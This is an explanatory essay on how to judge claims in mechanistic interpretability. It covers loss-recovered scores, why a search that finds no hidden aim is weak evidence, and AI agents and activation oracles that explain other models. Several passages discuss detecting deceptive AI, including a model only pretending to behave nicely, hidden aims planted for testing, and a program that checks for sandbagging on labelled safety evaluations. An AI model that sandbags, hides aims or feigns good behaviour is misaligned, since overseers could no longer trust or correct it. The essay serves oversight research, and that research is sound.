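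Researchers can also count cases instead of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 contributes the same concept, "John", both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron would appear to have two unrelated functions if it were judged only by the texts that activate it.

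All these percentages also depend on the choice of texts. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts it used. The writer suggests trying gibberish, sequences known to make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. People study a model's internals largely because they worry about what it will do in unexpected situations, so a high score on ordinary text may leave out the cases they care about most.

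### The share of loss recovered

Researchers often measure how much of a model an explanation captures by replacing part of the model with it. For example, they might replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how well the model still predicts text.

A language model's loss on a token is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. The usual score is:

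share of loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Removing one part raises the loss to 12, while replacing that part with the explanation raises it only to 2.5. The share of the loss recovered is (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2.0), or 95 per cent.

The score is high mainly because removing the part does so much damage. It does not show that only a twentieth of the part remains unexplained. A model that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the damaged model is worse than one that guesses at random. If the researchers had instead replaced the part's activations with their average values, the loss might have risen only to 3.0, and the same explanation would have recovered (3.0 − 2.5) / (3.0 − 2.0), or 50 per cent.

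A far weaker model may also have a loss of 2.5. Suppose that no model can get below 1.5, because text is partly unpredictable, and that halving the distance to that limit takes a hundred times as much training computation. The original model's loss is 0.5 above the limit, and the loss of the model with the explanation is 1.0 above it. The model with the explanation therefore performs like one trained with a hundredth of the computation, even though the score is 95 per cent.

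Real autoencoders had this problem in 2024. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Studying circuits requires inserting them in several layers, which may do more damage. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, basically agreed and added that removing a part by setting it to zero gives misleadingly high scores. Nanda also agreed but warned that the right curve for converting loss into computation is hard to find.

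The conversion matters because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training computation. Tigges and colleagues allowed a rise of 2.9 per cent. On the invented curve above, raising a loss of 2.0 by that much would be like cutting the training computation by about half. The figure for their model could be quite different, but a rise of 2.9 per cent isn't enough by itself to show that little is missing.

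Even a perfect score wouldn't show that anybody understood that part of the model. An exact copy of a layer recovers 100 per cent of the loss without explaining what the layer does. An autoencoder's score is the same whether people have interpreted all of its features or none.

### Why a score of zero need not be discouraging

Gao (2025) proposes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Someone describes when each feature is active, a simulator produces activations from the descriptions alone, and these replace the real ones. If the model still works as well as before, the descriptions have captured what matters for its performance. Gao also proposes testing whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

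Gao wrote in December 2025 that the strongest measures researchers could think of "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers had to use weaker ones. Goodfire published its figure of 73 per cent eleven months later. The figure comes from a test similar to the first test, but it covers the damage from removing single neurons, and only their strong activations.

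Gao thinks interpretability can progress despite the zeros by passing increasingly strict tests, in the same way that a teacher whose students all score zero on an exam can set an easier one to see who is improving, then make it harder as they improve. One could instead conclude from the zeros that full understanding is hopeless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in the same month, had already announced the team's move away from that goal.

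His main example is the task with Mary and John. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model does this task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and it leaves out the MLP layers. Gao's team trained new models that lack most connections, and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

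The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. An average over examples of the task may still contain useful information, such as that the sentence mentions two people. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which gives the circuit less information about the task.

This is progress on both simplicity and strictness, but the models were built to be easy to understand. Gao expects that researchers can extend the methods to existing models, but they have not yet shown this. He also says that neurons chosen at random from his team's models are much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. A clear account of a few circuits therefore can't support a claim about the whole model.

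Gao also thinks researchers have little incentive to make their tests harder, because a result that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour. Readers can help by checking which test produced a percentage before comparing it with another.

He thinks full understanding is worth pursuing because it would help researchers tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, for instance when judging whether a model is scheming. It should also be more likely to carry over to future models that work differently. He compares it to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step, instead of adding print statements and guessing. He admits it might be impossible.

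### Finding something and finding nothing

How much of a model someone has to understand depends on whether she claims that something is present in it or absent from it. An engineer needs only one good demonstration to show that a bracket classifier contains a neuron that detects early closing brackets, and she can leave the rest of the network unexplored. But to show that the network contains no hidden exception to the nesting rule, she has to rule out every place where one could be.

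Suppose somebody adds an extra neuron to the hand-made nesting network for strings of up to twenty brackets. The neuron's weights match one badly nested string of twenty brackets, with 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The neuron's weighted sum is 20 for that string and at most 19 for any other. It then subtracts 19 and replaces negative results with zero, so it is active on only one of the 2,097,150 possible strings. The network accepts a string whenever this neuron is active.

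The original network had 21 neurons. An engineer who correctly explains those but overlooks the new one has explained 95 per cent of the neurons and can predict every answer except one. She is right that the network detects early closing brackets, but wrong to claim that it has no exceptions. She could have found the exception by reading the weights of all 22 neurons. Nobody can check a large language model this way, because it has far too many neurons and a hidden mechanism might be spread over many of them.

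A high share of loss recovered doesn't help much either. If a hidden behaviour affects one token in a million, an explanation that misses it might raise the loss on that token by 10 but the average loss by only 0.00001. In the earlier example, such an explanation would recover 99.9999 per cent of the loss, even though it might miss the only thing the safety team was looking for.

Nanda makes a similar argument about deception. He is fairly hopeful that interpretability can show a model is misaligned, but he thinks failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model to be sure. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the tidier parts of a model, not in its long tail of messy special cases. If so, searching the tidy parts would provide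 stronger evidence than the share of neurons searched suggests.

A commenter on Gao's post extends the problem to ordinary questions about a model. To answer one perfectly, a person has to show that no hidden structure in the model would change the answer. An engineer who says "this circuit will make the network reject the string" is also claiming that nothing else will override the circuit. She can reduce the risk of being wrong by running the network on that string, but a claim about all strings of a certain kind still depends on what she hasn't examined.

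Ignoring every unsuccessful search would be too strict. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and their method finds 30 per cent of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 per cent. If the method found 95 per cent of hidden aims, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

A search that finds no hidden aim is informative to the extent that the method would have found one if it existed. Researchers can roughly estimate this by testing the method on models with planted aims, though an aim that arose by itself may be harder to find than one that researchers know how to plant. A team that finds nothing can honestly write, for example, "our method found 30 per cent of planted aims in similar models and found no hidden aim in this one". To write "this model has no hidden aim",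 the team would need a method that almost never misses one.

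## Whether a person, a team or a tool must hold the understanding

A team that reports finding no hidden aim in a model may have relied on software, and perhaps nobody on the team can explain how the model works. Somebody must pass the tests in the earlier sections, but those sections leave open whether that person may use instruments, rely on colleagues or repeat an AI system's answer.

Suppose a firm asks its staff why the hand-made nesting network rejects `())(`. Ana answers from memory. Ben needs an afternoon with the weights and a patching tool. Carla and Dev, who have each studied half of the network, work out the answer together. Ella types the question into an AI assistant and reads out the reply. They all correctly answer that closing brackets outnumber opening ones by the third position, so the third of the neurons that detect this is active and the network rejects the string.

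The firm can use any of these answers if it only wants to know about `())(`, but it has to ask a different question to find out who understands the network.

### Having an explanation and grasping it

In 2016 the philosopher Alison Hills described several abilities that distinguish a person who understands why something is so from one who only knows why. The person who understands can follow somebody else's explanation and give it in her own words. She can work out the fact from the reason and the reason from the fact, and can do the same in similar cases that nobody has explained to her.

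If Ella's assistant is reliable, she knows why the network rejects `())(`, but she may be unable to say what it would do with a different string. Hills concludes that people can't pass on understanding simply by telling each other things, as they can with knowledge, because hearing a reason doesn't give the listener the ability to use it.

Other philosophers disagree. Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding why something is true is a form of knowing why, which people pass on all the time. Kenneth Boyd argues that some understanding is easy enough to pass on. For example, someone who hears that a shop is shut because the owner is ill can work out that it will probably reopen when she recovers.

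Boyd's point seems right, and it also applies to Ella. If she has built similar networks herself, one sentence from the assistant may be all she needs to handle new strings as well as Ana does. So getting the explanation from an assistant doesn't show that she fails to understand it, and a tester can find out whether she does by asking her new questions.

### Taking the tool away and changing the question

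The tester should take away whatever supplied the answer and then change the question slightly, because repeating the original question would only test memory. For example, the tester could ask what the network will do with `())(` if somebody silences the third neuron. The network will accept the string, since the final balance is zero and no other neuron of this kind is active.

He could then ask the same about `()))((`. The running balance goes 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, so the third, fourth and fifth neurons are all active, and the network still rejects the string when the third is silenced. Someone who has only learned that "the third neuron causes the rejection" will probably get this wrong.

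The results might look like this:

| Who answers | What the tester takes away | Result on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing, since she used no tool | Answers both correctly |
| Ben | The weights and the patching tool | Can say what he would measure and what each result would mean, and answers correctly once he has them back |
| Carla and Dev | Each other | Neither can answer alone, but together they answer correctly |
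| Ella | The AI assistant | Can only repeat her first answer |

It would be unfair to conclude that Ben doesn't understand the network because he needs a tool to measure it. An astronomer also needs a telescope to measure a new star. Ben's tool supplies measurements, but he chooses what to measure and works out what the results mean. Ella's assistant did all of this for her. The tester should therefore let people keep their measuring instruments and take away only the tools that interpret the measurements for them. Researchers normally work as Ben does. When Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that circuits in his team's specially trained models are often simple enough to understand fully "with a day's work", he is describing somebody like Ben.

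### A team in which nobody knows the whole

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that explaining a circuit has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time. If each of them understands only a part, it is unclear who understands the whole circuit.

One answer is that the team must hold the understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes an account of understanding that can apply to machines as well as people. On this account, an agent understands a property of a system if the agent contains a model that tracks the property without just memorising it, dependable links connect the model's terms to the system, and the agent can use the model to derive predictions. None of these conditions requires the agent to be a single person, so a laboratory's staff, files and software could meet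 them together.

A laboratory that only stores the pieces of an explanation doesn't meet the requirement to derive predictions. Suppose Carla knows when each neuron is active, and Dev knows how the output depends on the neurons. If nobody combines their findings, the laboratory can't predict how silencing a neuron will change the output for `()))((`. Combining them can also go wrong. If Carla records the balances with their signs flipped and Dev doesn't realise this, they can both be right about their own halves and still make a wrong prediction. A test of a team should therefore include questions that no member can answer from their own part alone.

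Freeborn calls this account deliberately thin, and it leaves out causal mechanisms. A team that satisfies it has shown that it can systematically predict the network's behaviour, but may not have shown how the internals produce that behaviour. To show that, the team must also pass the intervention tests. If it does, Carla can truthfully say that the team understands the network, but not that she understands it herself.

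### More detail than a person can hold

Ana can remember the hand-made network because it has only 21 neurons. Nobody could remember a model that has a trillion weights. Just reading the weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32,000 years.

A commenter on Gao's post thinks humans can't fully understand a large AI system because the world is very detailed and AI systems take in much of that detail. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model. The commenter used to be more hopeful about good arguments that fall short of proof, but now thinks these are also hard to make in practice, because models can have backup parts and attention heads that push against the right answer.

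ARC gives an example of the same difficulty in an image classifier. An early neuron that detects curves is connected to a later one, so the natural prediction is that the later neuron will respond when the early one does. To prove this, somebody would have to show that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. ARC is willing to assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

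Few claims of understanding require perfect accuracy. Ben might say that 95 of his last 100 predictions about a circuit were right. That claim allows for some interference from parts he hasn't examined, and other people can check it.

### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC agrees that neural networks are too complex for people to understand fully, but concludes that the explanation doesn't have to be for people. It says most interpretability research seeks "partial, human understanding", while its own goal is "full, algorithmic understanding". The explanation would be written in a formal language for an algorithm that makes mechanistic estimates, and people might understand it no better than the network itself. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says perhaps it shouldn't be called "interpretability".

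No person would write such an explanation either. ARC hopes that a program can build it while the network is being trained, using about as much computation as the training. A researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote in a 2026 comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that, for a network with a trillion parameters, the aim is a single explanation of roughly the same size.

People already rely on some reasoning they haven't followed. A mathematician who trusts a proof checker can know a theorem is true without reading the proof. But a proof checker rejects any invalid step, whereas a false explanation can go unnoticed and make a mechanistic estimate badly wrong.

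The post, by a former ARC researcher, describes one way this could happen. Some patterns in a model's training text, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an explanation of the model has to take them as given. The writer worries about which other patterns can be taken as given. If the explanation also took as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it could fit everything the model had done so far without revealing that the model was only pretending, and nobody would notice the problem by reading a trillion numbers.

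The returned researcher replies that a method for finding explanations should favour simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good method should look for the machinery that produces the behaviour. This answer is sensible if ARC can build such a method. ARC hasn't yet tested this part of the plan because it first wants to explain networks whose inputs are easier to describe.

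In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. But ARC also needs the explanation to be not much harder to find than the network is to train, and the director thinks the chance of that is less than half. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. The director also says that the only way at present to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves some randomly generated maths problems is to run it and count.

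If ARC succeeds, its researchers may understand very well how the estimating algorithm works and why its estimates are usually right. They still won't understand the network in Hills's sense, because they won't be able to give the reasons for its behaviour themselves. They could honestly claim to have an explanation of the network and a tested way of using it.

### AI systems that explain other models

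AI systems already write explanations that people can read. According to Barez and colleagues, language models can now work as interpretability agents that choose and run the usual tools themselves. An agent might find that it can read a person's gender from a model's activations, turn this into a steering direction, and test whether the model uses that direction. Other agents study only the model's behaviour, so they can help people predict what the model will do but don't explain its mechanism.

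Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave it circuits that human researchers had already found, and had it explain what each part does. In each round, the agent examined its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls for each part. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with researchers' published explanations for six tasks.

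The agent did fairly well, though its explanations usually didn't match the human ones perfectly. It was about as accurate as a simpler system that explained a fixed set of results in one go, so letting the agent design its own experiments didn't clearly help.

Haklay and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the comparison. Researchers had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time, so the agent may have been right to disagree. Claude also seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. In those cases the agent, like Ella, may have repeated an explanation that somebody else had worked out.

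Other systems translate activations directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) asked four oracles to name secret words that models had learned but never wrote. They compared five ways of judging how far to trust an answer, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method.

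Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful information for any of the four. If the investigator could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts. The researchers could adjust this measure using only five secret words they already knew. A user who reads only one fluent answer has neither check.

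A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the method's developers found that the descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had been reading, and that further training didn't make these claims rarer. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

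*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that some of the false claims may come from the describing model's own knowledge. If the activation carries only "Eiffel Tower" and the description mentions Paris, the describing model could have added Paris itself, and a reader couldn't tell. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that descriptions can also leave out information the activation contains.

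Two tools may describe the same activation differently. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI monitors read a description and tried to pick out the true account of what a model was doing. They did somewhat worse with an oracle's answers than with an autoencoder's descriptions, and the two kinds of text shared only a minority of their concepts. A person relaying a tool's output would therefore have given a rather different account depending on which tool they used.

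### What a person who relies on a tool can claim

A person can learn something true about a model from a tool without understanding the model. What she can claim depends on how well somebody has tested the tool on similar questions. For example, Ella uses an oracle that correctly identified the secret word in 90 of 100 models where the word was known, and its answer for a new model is "gold". She has evidence that the new model's word is "gold", but no evidence that she understands how the model hides it.

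Some researchers want to build tools whose answers people can check. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to make predictions, such as the results of interventions on a model. The assistant would aim to understand the model completely, and people could often test its answers. In an early version, one network reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a second answers questions using only that list, which a person can also inspect.

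*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan for an assistant that turns a question about a model into a short computer program. One example program tests for sandbagging by giving the model twenty tasks, with and without a label identifying them as a safety evaluation. Another AI model rates each answer's quality from 0 to 10, and the assistant looks for a type of task on which the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Anyone can then run the program and examine the data.

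This is much better than a bare answer, because the user can see exactly what the program measured. But the assistant's example could still be a product of chance. Suppose the label has no effect, and the ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. A gap of more than 1.5 points will then appear for about 9 in every 1,000 types of task, so an assistant that searches through thousands of types will find many such gaps. The user can check for this by running the program again on new tasks of the same type. She also relies on the model that rates the answers, and even a real gap wouldn't show her what in the network causes it.

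A tool's past record is less reassuring when the tool is an AI model that nobody understands. The tool may do worse on a new kind of model than on the models it was tested on. ARC's director worries that people may one day be unable to tell whether their AI assistants have found a real threat or raised a false alarm. The best protection is to choose questions whose answers people can check without the assistant, though such checks are hardest for the rare and hidden behaviour people most want to know about.

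Ella could also use her assistant as a teacher. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform after reading their answers. Ella could keep asking about the network until she could work out for herself what silencing the third neuron does to `()))((`. She would then be able to answer the tester's questions with the assistant switched off, and could make the same claim as Ana.
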